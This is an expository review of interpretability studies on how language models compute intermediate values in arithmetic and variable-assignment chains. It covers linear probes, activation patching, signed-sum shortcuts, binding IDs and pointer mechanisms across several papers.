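Probing every position with linear probes avoids some of these problems. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues did this for nine models in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024, revised March 2026). They trained each probe on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. To guard against memorised sums, they kept any expression that appeared in the training problems, such as 1+2, out of the test problems.

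Their problems have five levels of difficulty, and every value is a single digit. Most of the comparison between models uses the third level, for instance A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?. Here B takes one step to compute and A takes two. Three solved examples show the model how to write out its steps before answering. Kudo and colleagues recorded the best accuracy at any position and layer before the model began to write:

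| Model | One-step value (B) | Two-step value (A) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.5% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.4% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 56.1% | 18.6% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 36.9% | 17.8% |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 37.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.2% | 17.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Once the models were writing their steps, probes could read both values with more than 93% accuracy in every model. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute the values as they write, rather than working out the answer beforehand.

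The other levels gave similar results. Putting the two equations in the order of calculation made little difference in Qwen2.5 7B, where the one-step value was readable with 49.2% accuracy and the two-step value with 21.6%. In three-step problems, before the model wrote anything, the values that take one, two and three steps were readable with 50.6%, 22.6% and 18.1% accuracy. The fourth level adds an equation that does not affect the answer. Its value was readable with 43.7% accuracy before writing and only 23.7% afterwards, which suggests that the model does not finish calculations that the answer does not depend on.

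### How much of the 18% is guessing

The two-step scores cluster around 18%, and five models score exactly 17.8%. If the probes were picking up partial results, the scores should vary from model to model, so this match would be an odd coincidence. A rule that depends only on the visible problem would explain it better.

The visible digit in A's equation narrows down the answer, much as the addends do in Yu's chains. Take A=d+B, and suppose that all pairs of digits d and B with a sum of at most 9 are equally likely. There are 55 such pairs. For a given d, the answer lies between d and 9, which leaves 10 − d equally likely options. A probe that knows d and guesses as well as possible is right with probability

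Σ (10 − d)/55 × 1/(10 − d) = 10/55 = 18.2%

where the sum runs over the ten digits. Subtraction gives the same result, because A=d-B leaves d + 1 options and there are again 55 pairs. The probe doesn't even need to know the digit. After a plus sign the most common answer is 9, which comes from 10 of the 55 pairs, and after a minus sign it is 0, with the same frequency. The operator alone is therefore enough to reach 18.2%, where guessing without it would score 10%.

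The 18.2% figure is a calculation, not a finding of the paper. Kudo and colleagues pick digits and operators at random and require every value to be a single digit, but do not state how often each valid combination occurs. If all valid combinations are equally likely, the 18.2% holds for the full two-step problem. With 2,000 test problems, a score of 17.8% is well within the margin of error of that figure. Most of the two-step scores are therefore not evidence that a model had computed anything about A.

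The same assumption can also account for the higher scores. There are 1,210 valid two-step problems, counting both operators and all three digits. A probe with access to everything except one of the digits in B's equation can distinguish 310 patterns and get one problem right in each, for an accuracy of 310/1,210, or 25.6%. The highest two-step score in the table is 26.0%. For B, a probe with access to the operator and one of its two digits can also reach 25.6%. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo score only a few points above that, but the Qwen models score about twice as much or better, so their hidden states must contain information about both of B's digits, whether or not the model has added them.

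Scores of 50% to 67% are harder to interpret. Kudo and colleagues count a value as computed only when a probe exceeds 90% accuracy, but a probe can score lower even for a digit that appears in the question. When Shalev Merin repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the first digit of B's equation with 59% accuracy, well below that threshold. Probes that compared prompts differing in a single digit recovered it perfectly.

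### When the model may not write

The models in these experiments were about to write out their steps and had little need to compute them in advance, so the result doesn't show what a model does when it must answer at once. Kudo and colleagues test this case in an appendix by giving the model three solved examples that show only the final answer. Qwen2.5 7B then solved 77.8% of the problems. Before it began its reply, a probe could read the one-step value with 69.1% accuracy and the two-step value with 40.8%, up from 50.5% and 17.9% when written steps were to follow. The 40.8% is well above what a probe lacking one digit would get from the visible digits and operators. The model appears to compute more in advance when it cannot write the steps down, or at least to bring more of the operands together.

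During the reply, the figures were 79.2% for the one-step value and 80.7% for the two-step. Since neither value reached 90% at any position, Kudo and colleagues suggest that the values are probably missing from the hidden states when the model gets a problem wrong. However, 90% is hard to reach because the probes had to predict the correct answer, and the model's answer was correct in 77.8% of problems. A probe that perfectly recovered the model's upcoming answer would score 77.8%, so 80.7% is roughly what one would expect even if that answer were fully readable.

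Shalev Merin tested more directly whether Qwen2.5-7B carries the one-step value forward when it answers at once. The problems a=1+b, b=3+2 and a=2+b, b=2+2 both have the answer 6, but b is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. If the first problem received only the second problem's b, its answer would become 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 6. The prompt has five tokens between the end of b's equation and the token where the model gives its answer. In 2,000 pairs of problems that the model had solved, Shalev Merin replaced the hidden states at all five tokens, after every layer, with those from the other problem. This produced the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the states at the digit that differed between the two equations for b produced it in 88% to 90%.

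The model could instead store b at the last digit of b's equation, the first position where it has everything needed to compute b. To test this, Shalev Merin used pairs that shared that last digit and differed in the first, as in the example. Replacing the states at the last digit produced the predicted answer in 6% of pairs, so any running value there has little effect. Most of the information seems to travel directly from each digit's position to the end of the prompt, late in the model's 28 layers. Replacing a digit's state still changed the answer in 40% to 70% of pairs after layer 22, but in no more than 2% after layer 23.

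These experiments do not rule out a partial calculation. In other pairs, the two problems had different answers but the same first operand in a's equation. Replacing the five tokens then produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, mostly because of the equals sign just before the answer. Evidently, something that depends on b reaches that token in a form the model can combine with the first operand. The late transfer is also compatible with a memorised table of answers for each set of three digits, which is plausible with such small numbers.

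### Sums computed at the last token

Larger numbers make a memorised table much less plausible. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B sums of three numbers between 0 and 100, and it immediately answered 99.4% of them correctly. They then removed, in three stages, as much of the model's computation as they could without losing the right answers.

Mamidanna and colleagues first prevented the tokens from sharing information in the early layers. In 42+20+15, for example, they replaced the hidden state of the 20 with its average over many sums that had a 20 in the same place but other numbers around it. The average could still represent the number 20 and that it belonged to a sum of three numbers, but it contained no information about the 42. Simpler replacements, such as the token's original vector, made the model fail completely. With averages, they could replace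 the states in the first 15 of the model's 32 layers with hardly any loss of accuracy, but accuracy collapsed when they included one more layer.

In the remaining layers, they stopped every token except the last from attending to the others. (All tokens could still attend to the marker that opens the text, which the model cannot do without.) This had no noticeable effect either. Finally, they let the last token attend to the others in only two layers, 15 and 16 (counting from 0). The restricted model solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model had solved.

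In this reduced model, no position before the last can hold 42 + 20, because the early states contain only averages and the earlier tokens receive nothing from one another after that. The last token collects the three numbers within two layers and does all the adding. A running sum at the plus signs, of the kind Chen and colleagues describe, is therefore not necessary for sums of three numbers in this model.

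A running sum could still exist in the full model as a second route to the answer, but other tests suggest that the full model works in much the same way as the reduced one. When Mamidanna and colleagues disrupted only the last token's attention to the other tokens in layer 15, accuracy dropped sharply on every type of problem they tried. Removing 59 of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 from the full model left its accuracy at 98.8%. Three of the five remaining heads each attend mainly to a different one of the three numbers. With the logit lens, the correct total becomes clearly visible around layer 24 in both models.

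The model may still add the numbers one at a time at the last token. The heads that attend to the second and third numbers are in layer 15, and the one that attends to the first is in layer 16, so the model could start adding the second and third before it has the first. That would match the order in which Chen and colleagues' probes found partial sums, starting from the last numbers. Mamidanna and colleagues did not probe for partial sums in these layers, so their results do not show whether the model adds in two steps or combines all three numbers at once.

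The reduced model also works on a narrower range of problems than the full one. It handles some other wordings well, such as "The sum of 42 and 20 is", but of the additions that the full model could do, it solved only 0.5% in word problems about cookies and 0.1% in short Python programs that assign two numbers to variables and print their sum. Yu's chains are more like these programs than like plain sums, since a model has to match names to values before it can add. The computation that Mamidanna and colleagues removed appears to be necessary for that.

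## Step-by-step arithmetic and shortcuts in trained models

Llama 3 8B can add three numbers without keeping a running sum at the plus signs, but transformers may still be able to work step by step. Researchers can test this by training a small model from scratch, which lets them control every problem it sees. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, did this with a 12-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They found that the layout of the training problems largely determined whether the model computed each value in turn.

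### Lines in a fixed order

Lin and colleagues use chains of one to five additions and subtractions, such as a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d, where the model has to give c at once. Every line after the first combines the previous variable with a new number. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap round after 22 and 20 + 5 is 2. For each length from two to five steps, they generated 25,000 chains and gave each one two sets of variable names. They left a chain out of the test if its earlier steps, beyond the first, matched those of a training chain, because the model might then have recalled an intermediate value instead of computing it.

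When the lines always came in the order of calculation, the model solved 100% of new problems with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although its training data contained no chains that long.

To trace the calculation, the researchers changed one number in a problem, patched hidden states from the changed problem into the original, and measured how far the score of the correct answer fell. Replacing one state at a time had little effect, so they replaced the states of two neighbouring tokens in two neighbouring layers together. When they changed the first number, the states that mattered most were at the end of the first line in early layers, at the end of the second line in somewhat later layers, and so on, forming a diagonal on a grid of positions and layers. This pattern fits a model that finishes one line before it starts the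 next. In an associative scan, which combines neighbouring steps in pairs and then pairs of pairs, the effect would skip some lines.

A second experiment tested what these states contain. In the example above, a is 10 and d is 15. Changing the first two lines to a=4+1 and d=a+10 makes a equal to 5 but leaves d at 15. If the model stores d at the end of the second line, copying that state from one problem to the other should have no effect. If it stores only the visible numbers there, copying the state should bring in a 10 that doesn't fit the rest of the problem. Lin and colleagues found that the effect of copying faded between the second and third lines when d stayed the same, but remained strong when d changed. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because the experiment uses no classifier that could have done the addition itself.

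They also limited how far back each token could attend. Each line is six tokens long, so with a limit of six tokens (including itself), the last token of a line can attend only to its own line. With this limit, the model could no longer solve five-step problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the limit was wide enough to include the previous line. A model that collected all the numbers directly at the last token, as Llama 3 8B seems to do for plain sums, would need to attend much further back.

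The fixed order makes the task easier because each line uses the result of the line before. The model doesn't need the variable names and can apply the next operation to the latest result.

### Adding signed numbers

Lin and colleagues then trained a model on the same kind of chains with the lines shuffled, using up to five different orders for each chain. This model had to work out which line came next, and its accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. When the lines were in the order of calculation, it solved 100% of problems with two steps, 87% with three, 57% with four and 43% with five. Its scores were slightly lower when the lines were reversed or randomly ordered, at 38% and 37% for five steps.

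The model's mistakes depended heavily on whether a line subtracted a variable. Take this chain:

a=6+2, b=a-3, c=4+b

Working step by step gives a=8, b=5 and c=9. Adding the numbers with their signs gives the same final answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. This shortcut needs no intermediate values, and it works with the lines in any order. If the second line is instead b=3-a, then b is 3 − 8 = −5, or 18 modulo 23, and c is 22. The shortcut gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, which is wrong because subtracting a reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2. The correct sum is −6 − 2 + 3 + 4 = −1, which is 22 modulo 23.

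The table gives the model's accuracy on problems whose lines are in the order of calculation, by the number of lines that subtract a variable. Each figure comes from 100 problems, and guessing would score about 4%.

| Steps | No subtracted variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

By comparison, the results of the model trained on a fixed order varied only slightly on this test, even on seven-step problems, so subtracting a variable is not in itself too hard for a transformer of this size.

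The overall score of 43% at five steps doesn't show this pattern. A quarter of the lines after the first subtract a variable, so 0.75⁴, or 32%, of five-step problems contain no such line. Accuracy on these problems is 92%, so they contribute about 29 of the 43 percentage points.

The shortcut explains only part of what the model does. If the model only added signed numbers, a single subtracted variable would reduce its accuracy to about chance, but it still solved 83% of three-step problems with one. Even high accuracy on such problems would not prove that a model calculates step by step. A number's sign flips once for each subtracted variable between it and the answer, so a model could count these flips and add everything at the end.

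### More data and pretrained weights

In their main text, Lin and colleagues conclude that models fail to learn step-by-step calculation when the order varies. Further experiments in their appendix weaken this conclusion. Doubling the number of layers to 24 did not help a model trained from scratch, but starting from the weights of an ordinary pretrained model did, and so did adding more chains. These are the results for five-step problems with randomly ordered lines:

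| Model | No subtracted variable | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers, from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-2, 24 layers, pretrained | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| Same, 50,000 chains per length | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| Same, 500,000 five-step chains | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

A model that scores 95% with two subtracted variables must do more than add signed numbers. The remaining failures may come partly from a lack of examples. Only one five-step chain in 256 subtracts a variable in all four possible lines, or about 98 of the original 25,000. The model trained on a fixed order succeeded with equally few, but it could learn one operation and repeat it on every line. Lin and colleagues still maintain that more data does not teach the model a general method, citing its results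 on six-step problems, which are longer than any it was trained on.

They also patched the pretrained 24-layer model on three-step problems and found signs that its method depends on the problem. When no line subtracted a variable, only the states at the numbers and at the output affected the answer. With a line such as b=3-a, the state at the variable a also affected the answer. The model may therefore compute an intermediate value only when the shortcut would fail.

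### The same test on large models

Lin and colleagues gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and told them to answer without any working. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% on problems with no subtracted variables to about 30% on problems with two, and the other models also failed on most problems with two. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two.

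The pattern was similar when the researchers wrote the problems in words, for example "S's number of apples equals 6 minus C's number of apples". With the sentences in the order of calculation, GPT-4o scored 94%, 47% and 28% with zero, one and two subtracted variables, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 98%, 79% and 35%. Reversing the order of the sentences reduced Claude's score with two subtracted variables to 5%.

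A general weakness in subtraction is unlikely to explain these results. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) reports that models which add almost perfectly often leave out the minus sign when the result of a subtraction is negative, although probes suggest that their hidden states contain the relevant information. But Lin and colleagues gave the large models only problems whose values all lie between 0 and 22, so no result was negative. The models also handled subtractions such as b=a-3 well in the problems without a subtracted variable.

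It is less clear whether large models rely mainly on this shortcut. Lin and colleagues found that the order of the lines mattered much less than subtracted variables did, as we would expect if the models just add signed numbers. But Qwen2.5-72B did much worse on Yu's reversed chains, which never subtract a variable, so it did not rely on the shortcut alone, at least on those chains.

All four models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the test on newer models. Newer models can answer factual questions with more hops at once, so the 30% figure may not hold for them.

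### Passing vectors back before the answer

Multiplication makes it harder to skip the intermediate values. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* uses chains in which each step multiplies the current value by a new number and adds 1, modulo 50:

s₁ = x₁, sₜ = sₜ₋₁ · xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

A two-hop chain has inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃, an intermediate value s₂ and an answer s₃. With inputs 3, 4 and 5, s₂ is 13 and s₃ is 66, or 16 modulo 50.

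The study trained a three-layer transformer with a method called CODI. After reading the problem, the model produces six vectors in turn, each fed back as its next input without being turned into a word, and then answers. Each vector requires another forward pass through all the layers, so the results don't directly measure how much a single pass can do. During training, the same network is also trained to write out every value, and an extra objective makes its hidden state just before the answer similar whether it writes out the values or uses the vectors.

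On two-hop chains, the logit lens recovered s₂ at all six vectors. To test whether the model used it, the researchers replaced the state at one position with the state from a chain with a different s₂ but the same last number. At the marker just before the first vector, this produced the other chain's answer in 90% of cases. The figure was 80% at the first vector, 72% at the second and only 0.5% at the fifth. The model can still use the fifth vector, since accuracy was 47% when the answer position could attend to that vector but not to the others or the markers around them. Swapping it alone probably has little effect because the earlier vectors still carry the original value.

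On three-hop chains, both intermediate values were readable in most training runs. The first appeared early in the six vectors and the second near the end. With four or more hops, usually only the last intermediate value was readable, or sometimes the last two. This was still true at 31 hops, and using anywhere from 1 to 20 vectors made little difference.

The choice of modulus helps explain why the early values disappear. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so s = 3 and s = 8 both lead to 31. After that step, the answer can no longer depend on whether s was 3 or 8. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 share a factor with 50 and merge some values in this way. The chance that none of the last three multipliers merges values is (20/49)³, or about 7%. The model can therefore often do well on long chains with little information about the early values.

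A prime modulus removes this help because no multiplier merges values. With modulus 41, even the last intermediate value was unreadable on long chains. The model's accuracy across chains of up to 32 numbers was 8.7%, compared with 44.0% for modulus 50. If each length is equally common, a model would score about 8.5% by solving only chains of one or two numbers and guessing the rest. The same small transformer scored 100% with either modulus when it wrote out its steps.

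The researchers repeated the test with tables that map each of 50 states to another state. On five-hop problems, every intermediate value was readable when all the tables mapped two or more states to the same one, and none was readable when no table did. When only some of the tables did, only the late values were readable. The number of hops alone therefore does not determine whether the full sequence is readable.

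### What a model works out before writing

A model that writes out its steps may still do some work in advance. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models from scratch on artificial word problems with up to 21 operations, again modulo 23. The sentences come in random order, and some describe quantities that aren't needed for the answer. For example, if X=3+2, E=3+X and Y=X+2, a solution for Y should leave out E. The training solutions contained only the necessary steps, and the models learned to leave out nearly all unnecessary ones.

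Ye and colleagues tested how early a model's hidden states encode which quantities it needs to solve a problem. They stopped the model before its first written step, added the name of one quantity to the prompt, and trained a linear classifier on the final hidden state, along with a small adjustment to the input vectors. For problems with 21 operations, the classifier predicted with 99.6% accuracy whether the answer depended on that quantity. A similar probe, applied before the question appeared, predicted whether one quantity depended on another, and was right about 99% of the time for pairs where the dependency existed.

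These probes detect a plan rather than a running sum. Ye and colleagues also trained a probe for each quantity's value, but they labelled the value as unknown until the model had written it down, so the probe could not show whether the model had computed a number ahead of time. The method also cannot show when the planning happens, because the model's layers process the added name and could work out the dependency at that point. A comparison with untrained networks shows that the classifier and the adjustment cannot work out the dependency by themselves, but it does not show when the trained model does so.

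The plan does seem to affect what the models write. When they included an unnecessary quantity in an otherwise correct solution, the probe had wrongly marked it as necessary in 51% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and the length of the problem. Probes on a 20-layer model suggest that it builds the plan layer by layer. In early layers, the probes identified the quantities closest to the question, and in later layers, they identified those further back. Deeper models did better on the task as a whole. On problems with 21 operations, a 20-layer model solved 99.8%, while a 4-layer model about twice its size solved 71.7%.

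In the critical review *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, Davis (2024) objects that the problems are nonsensical and far more uniform than real word problems. This is a good reason not to apply the accuracy figures to ordinary language models. Davis also argues that the short solutions imply a plan, because a model could not reliably leave out unnecessary steps without working out the solution first. This argument is too strong, because to write its first step, a model needs to find only one necessary quantity that it can already compute. The short solutions do not by themselves show that it has identified all of them.

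### Training conditions for ordered values

Intermediate values are more likely to appear in order when the layout is fixed, so that the previous result is in a predictable place at each step, and when the model has been trained on written steps. Some of the evidence on training comes from the CODI model. When the researchers removed the training in writing out values, its vectors no longer reliably contained even the last intermediate value. Removing only the objective that matched the two modes did not have this effect. Yu's Mistral, whose values also became readable in order, had been trained on written steps too.

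Training only on answers can fail completely when the steps draw on memorised facts. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025) taught 12-layer GPT-2 models facts about 1,000 invented entities, but trained them on two-hop questions about only 90% of these. A model trained to answer directly got every question about those entities right, but none about the other 10%. A model trained to write the middle entity first got 100% on both groups. Lin and colleagues' model could learn to connect the steps from answers alone, perhaps because the prompt contained every line of the chain.

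Intermediate values do not always appear in order, even when the layout is fixed. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* also trained ordinary transformers to answer the multiplication chains in one forward pass. In a three-layer model, the logit lens showed the intermediate values of five-hop chains in order, each at the position of the next input. In a five-layer model, it showed almost no intermediate values.

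Even the three-layer result does not show that the model carried out five steps one after another, because three layers at one step per layer allow only three steps. The model may have combined some steps in parallel, or estimated the later values from the last few inputs, since many multipliers map different earlier values to the same result.

The order of the lines can also allow such parallel work. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer on four-step chains of linked number pairs, such as 59→67, 67→74 and 74→42. Its accuracy stayed at 35% to 40%, and the study's theory predicts that it can solve a chain only if the pairs come in certain orders. In one example, 67→74 had to come after both of the other pairs, where it can connect to both neighbours in the same layer.

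## Following a chain of variable assignments

In a chain of assignments such as b=8, q=b, z=q, a model only has to match names and copy a digit, so researchers can follow the same 8 from line to line. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on 17-line programs and did this both during and after training.

### From guessing to looking up

A line in these programs can refer only to a variable that an earlier line has defined, so the first line always assigns a digit and every chain runs from top to bottom. Each later line has a 30% chance of assigning a digit and a 70% chance of copying another variable. When a line copies, the program generator chooses which chain to extend with a probability proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so most programs contain several long chains, only one of which matters for the answer. In early experiments with simpler programs, models could rely on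 rules such as giving the value of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues also balanced the dataset so that chains of one, two, three and four assignments were equally common among the queries.

The model resembles GPT-2, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 37.8 million parameters. It learned in three phases. In the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there until about step 14,000. In this phase, the model was right more than 90% of the time when the answer was on the first line and about 65% of the time when it was on the second, which suggests that it was picking a digit from one of these lines. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Accuracy then jumped again, and the finished model solved more than 99.9% of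 the test programs.

Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. In a separate run, the researchers left 10% of the variable-digit combinations out of the training data. The model reached about the same accuracy, so it had not just memorised the combinations.

### The path of the 8

Wu and colleagues traced how a model follows the chain b=8, q=b, z=q. They ran the program with another digit in place of the 8, patched hidden states from that run into the original one at a time, and checked whether the model now favoured the new digit. Patching had this effect at the 8, the b in q=b, the q in z=q, the z in the query, and the colon after it, where the model gives its answer. The digit moves along this path through the layers, reaching the right-hand sides of the later lines between layers 6 and 9 and the variable in the query by layer 10.

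They then patched the output of one attention head at a time. The first hop depends mainly on head 6.5 (layer 6, head 5) and less on 7.7. The second and third hops depend mainly on heads 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4. Heads 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 bring the digit to the colon.

Head 8.3 takes part in two different hops. A head applies the same matrices at every position, so it can do this if every line stores its result in the same format. The state at the 8 in b=8 would have to record both the value 8 and the name b. At the next line, q=b, the head could match the b on the right with that name and copy the 8. The state at that b would then hold the value 8 and the name q, so the head could repeat the step at z=q.

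Wu and colleagues found such a format at the input to layer 6. They reduced the 512-dimensional states on the right-hand sides to 256 principal components, the directions along which the states vary most. They then trained one linear classifier to predict the digit and another to predict the variable name on the left of the line. A penalty pushed each classifier to use few components, leaving 10 for the digit and 26 for the name. To test whether the model uses them, they swapped only these components between programs, which had the predicted effect in 92% of cases for digits and 87% for names.

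A head that serves two hops still can't perform both in sequence in a single forward pass, because the 8 can reach z=q only in a later layer than the one where it reaches q=b. Head 8.3 may perform the second hop in some programs and the third in others, or it may strengthen a copy begun in an earlier layer. The published results combine many programs, so they don't distinguish between these possibilities.

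### Early rules in the finished model

The model kept the rule about the first line throughout training, although the rule about the second line faded. When the answer is on the first line and the chain has at least two assignments, layer 1 moves the digit to the final colon without passing it through the lines in between. Even late in training, patching the colon's state at layer 2 changed the answer in more than 80% of these programs. The near-perfect test score therefore comes from two methods, only one of which follows the chain.

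In unfamiliar programs, the general method does not always override the rule when necessary, as Wu and colleagues describe it doing. In their tests on programs of 2 to 25 lines, accuracy stayed high when the answer was on the second line or later. When it was on the first line, accuracy dropped sharply in programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, although the general method could in principle have solved these too.

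The model solves chains of four assignments, but the patching signal disappears after the second line of the chain. One possible reason is that several positions hold the digit, so replacing one changes little. Another is that the later lines hold a variable name instead of a digit for most of the forward pass. This kind of patching cannot detect a name because the two versions of the program differ only in the digit.

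This matters for the claim that the model follows one link per layer. The evidence for shorter chains fits that claim reasonably well, since the digit appears further along the chain in later layers. But a model that can also copy variable names could go faster. In the chain b=8, q=b, z=q, y=z, one layer could copy the 8 to q, the name b to z, and the name q to y. In the next layer, z could get the 8 by looking up b, and y could get it by looking up q. Each further layer would roughly double the distance covered, as in an associative scan. Wu and colleagues did not test for this method, but it would leave gaps in the digit's path.

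The finished model's accuracy also remained high on longer chains, with up to 13 assignments, if the answer was not on the first two lines. A model that followed one link per layer would need more than 12 layers to do this. However, the result is weaker than it looks if these programs had 16 assignments, like those in training. A 13-assignment chain that starts after line 2 would fill 13 of the remaining 14 lines, leaving room for at most one other digit below line 2. A model could therefore often find the answer by looking for a digit below line 2, without following the chain.

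### What the line-end probes missed

Wu and colleagues also tried to read the program's whole state with linear probes. At the end of each line, the probes had to predict the current value of every letter from a to z, or that it had none. In the best layer, the probes were right for 31% of the variables that had a value and got the complete state right 8.9% of the time. One in 16 of these positions is the end of the first line, when only one variable has a value, so probes that got the complete state right only there would do so 6.25% of the time.

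They conclude that the model tracks only the assignments it needs. This cannot be quite right, because the query comes last and cannot affect the hidden states of the lines above it. If the hidden state at the line z=q encodes the 8 when the query is z, it also does so when the query is another variable. The model must therefore process the distractor chains in the same way. A better explanation is that each line stores the value of its own variable and no single position stores them all. In addition, the probes read the newline tokens, whereas patching had found the digit one token earlier, on the right-hand side of the assignment.

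### Tags that connect names and values

Pretrained language models also have to connect names with values, even when there is no chain to follow. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave Meta's LLaMA 30B short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair a tag, called a *binding ID*, and adds it to the hidden states of both the person and the country:

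state of person in pair k = f(person) + u(k)

state of country in pair k = g(country) + v(k)

The vectors u(k) and v(k) depend on the pair but not on the names in it. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose tag matches Bob's.

If the tags are added, it should be possible to swap them without changing the names. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the states of second countries over many texts and subtracted the average for first countries. The contributions of particular countries largely cancel, leaving v(1) − v(0), with pairs numbered from 0. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should connect Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. They estimated the corresponding difference for people in the same way. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

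| Change to the hidden states | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap tags of countries | 0% | 3% |
| Swap tags of people | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Same changes to both, in random directions | 97% | 100% |

Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, which is hard to explain if the swaps merely damaged the hidden states. In other tests, replacing a country's whole state with one from another text made the model answer with the new country's capital. Moving the two people's encoded positions past each other had almost no effect, so the tag is not just a token's position in the text, though it may still record which pair came first.

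Models seem to use similar tags for different subjects. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from a task about coloured shapes. Accuracy was 71%, compared with 88% with the task's own tags and 30% with no tags. Tags appeared in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but not in every task. In one question-answering task, the model connected the items directly instead.

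### Pointers instead of values

With such tags, a model can pass along a *pointer*, which is information about where to find a value, and fetch the value later. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) found this in Llama 7B. The prompts place objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F", and end with "Box F contains the". When the outputs of all other heads were replaced with their averages, a set of 72 attention heads reached the same 66% accuracy as the full model. Three groups of these heads pass the position of the correct item to the last token. The fourth and largest group uses that position to attend to "apple" and copy it.

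Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, showed when the hidden state switches from holding a pointer to holding the value. They gave Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the correct answer is coffee. In another story, tea is mentioned first and is the correct answer. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the tea story into the original story. If that state contained the value, the model should answer "tea". If it contained a pointer to the first drink, the model should answer "beer", which is not the correct answer to either story.

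Copying the state from layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", while copying it from layers after 56 made the model answer "tea". Between layers 34 and 52, the model had already determined which drink was correct, but the last token did not yet hold the drink's name in a form that affected the answer.

A probe for the value can fail in these layers even when the model goes on to answer correctly. If the drinks are random, a pointer to the second one doesn't indicate whether it is coffee or tea. The model can resolve the pointer by attending to the story, but the probe's only input is one hidden state. A sensitive probe could still detect traces left by copies of the drinks' names, as Shalev Merin found for other parts of a prompt. It would then succeed without reading the information the model uses.

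Prakash, Shapira and colleagues suggest that pointers are useful because a model reads the text before it sees the question. The model can store information with the tags needed to find it later, instead of preparing an answer to every possible question, but this requires an extra look-up. In the stories, the model uses the character and the container at the last token to find the position of the correct drink, then uses that position to retrieve the drink itself. A question that nominally has one step can therefore take two serial look-ups.

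Word order can make a pointer unavoidable. In "Ann loves pie", the state at "Ann" cannot contain "pie", because "pie" comes later. To answer "Who loves pie?", a model therefore cannot search for a person whose state contains "pie". It can instead find "pie", read the information there that points back to Ann, and then retrieve her name.

### Several ways to find the same item

Models use more than one kind of pointer. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by the question of what Tim loves. They patched in the last token's state from another prompt, in which Ann comes second and loves pie and the question is what Ann loves. A pointer to the second position would lead to "jam", one that uses Ann's name would lead to "ale", and one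 directly to the word "pie" would lead to "pie".

All three effects occurred. In lists of 20 pairs or triples, the position largely determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers from Google's Gemma 2 2B, and many of the other answers were items near the indicated position. The other two kinds of pointer are more precise and help make up for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a simple formula that adds the effects of all three, with a wide peak around the position and a narrow one for each of the others. The formula scored about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the model's probabilities. A formula based only on position scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all items as equally likely.

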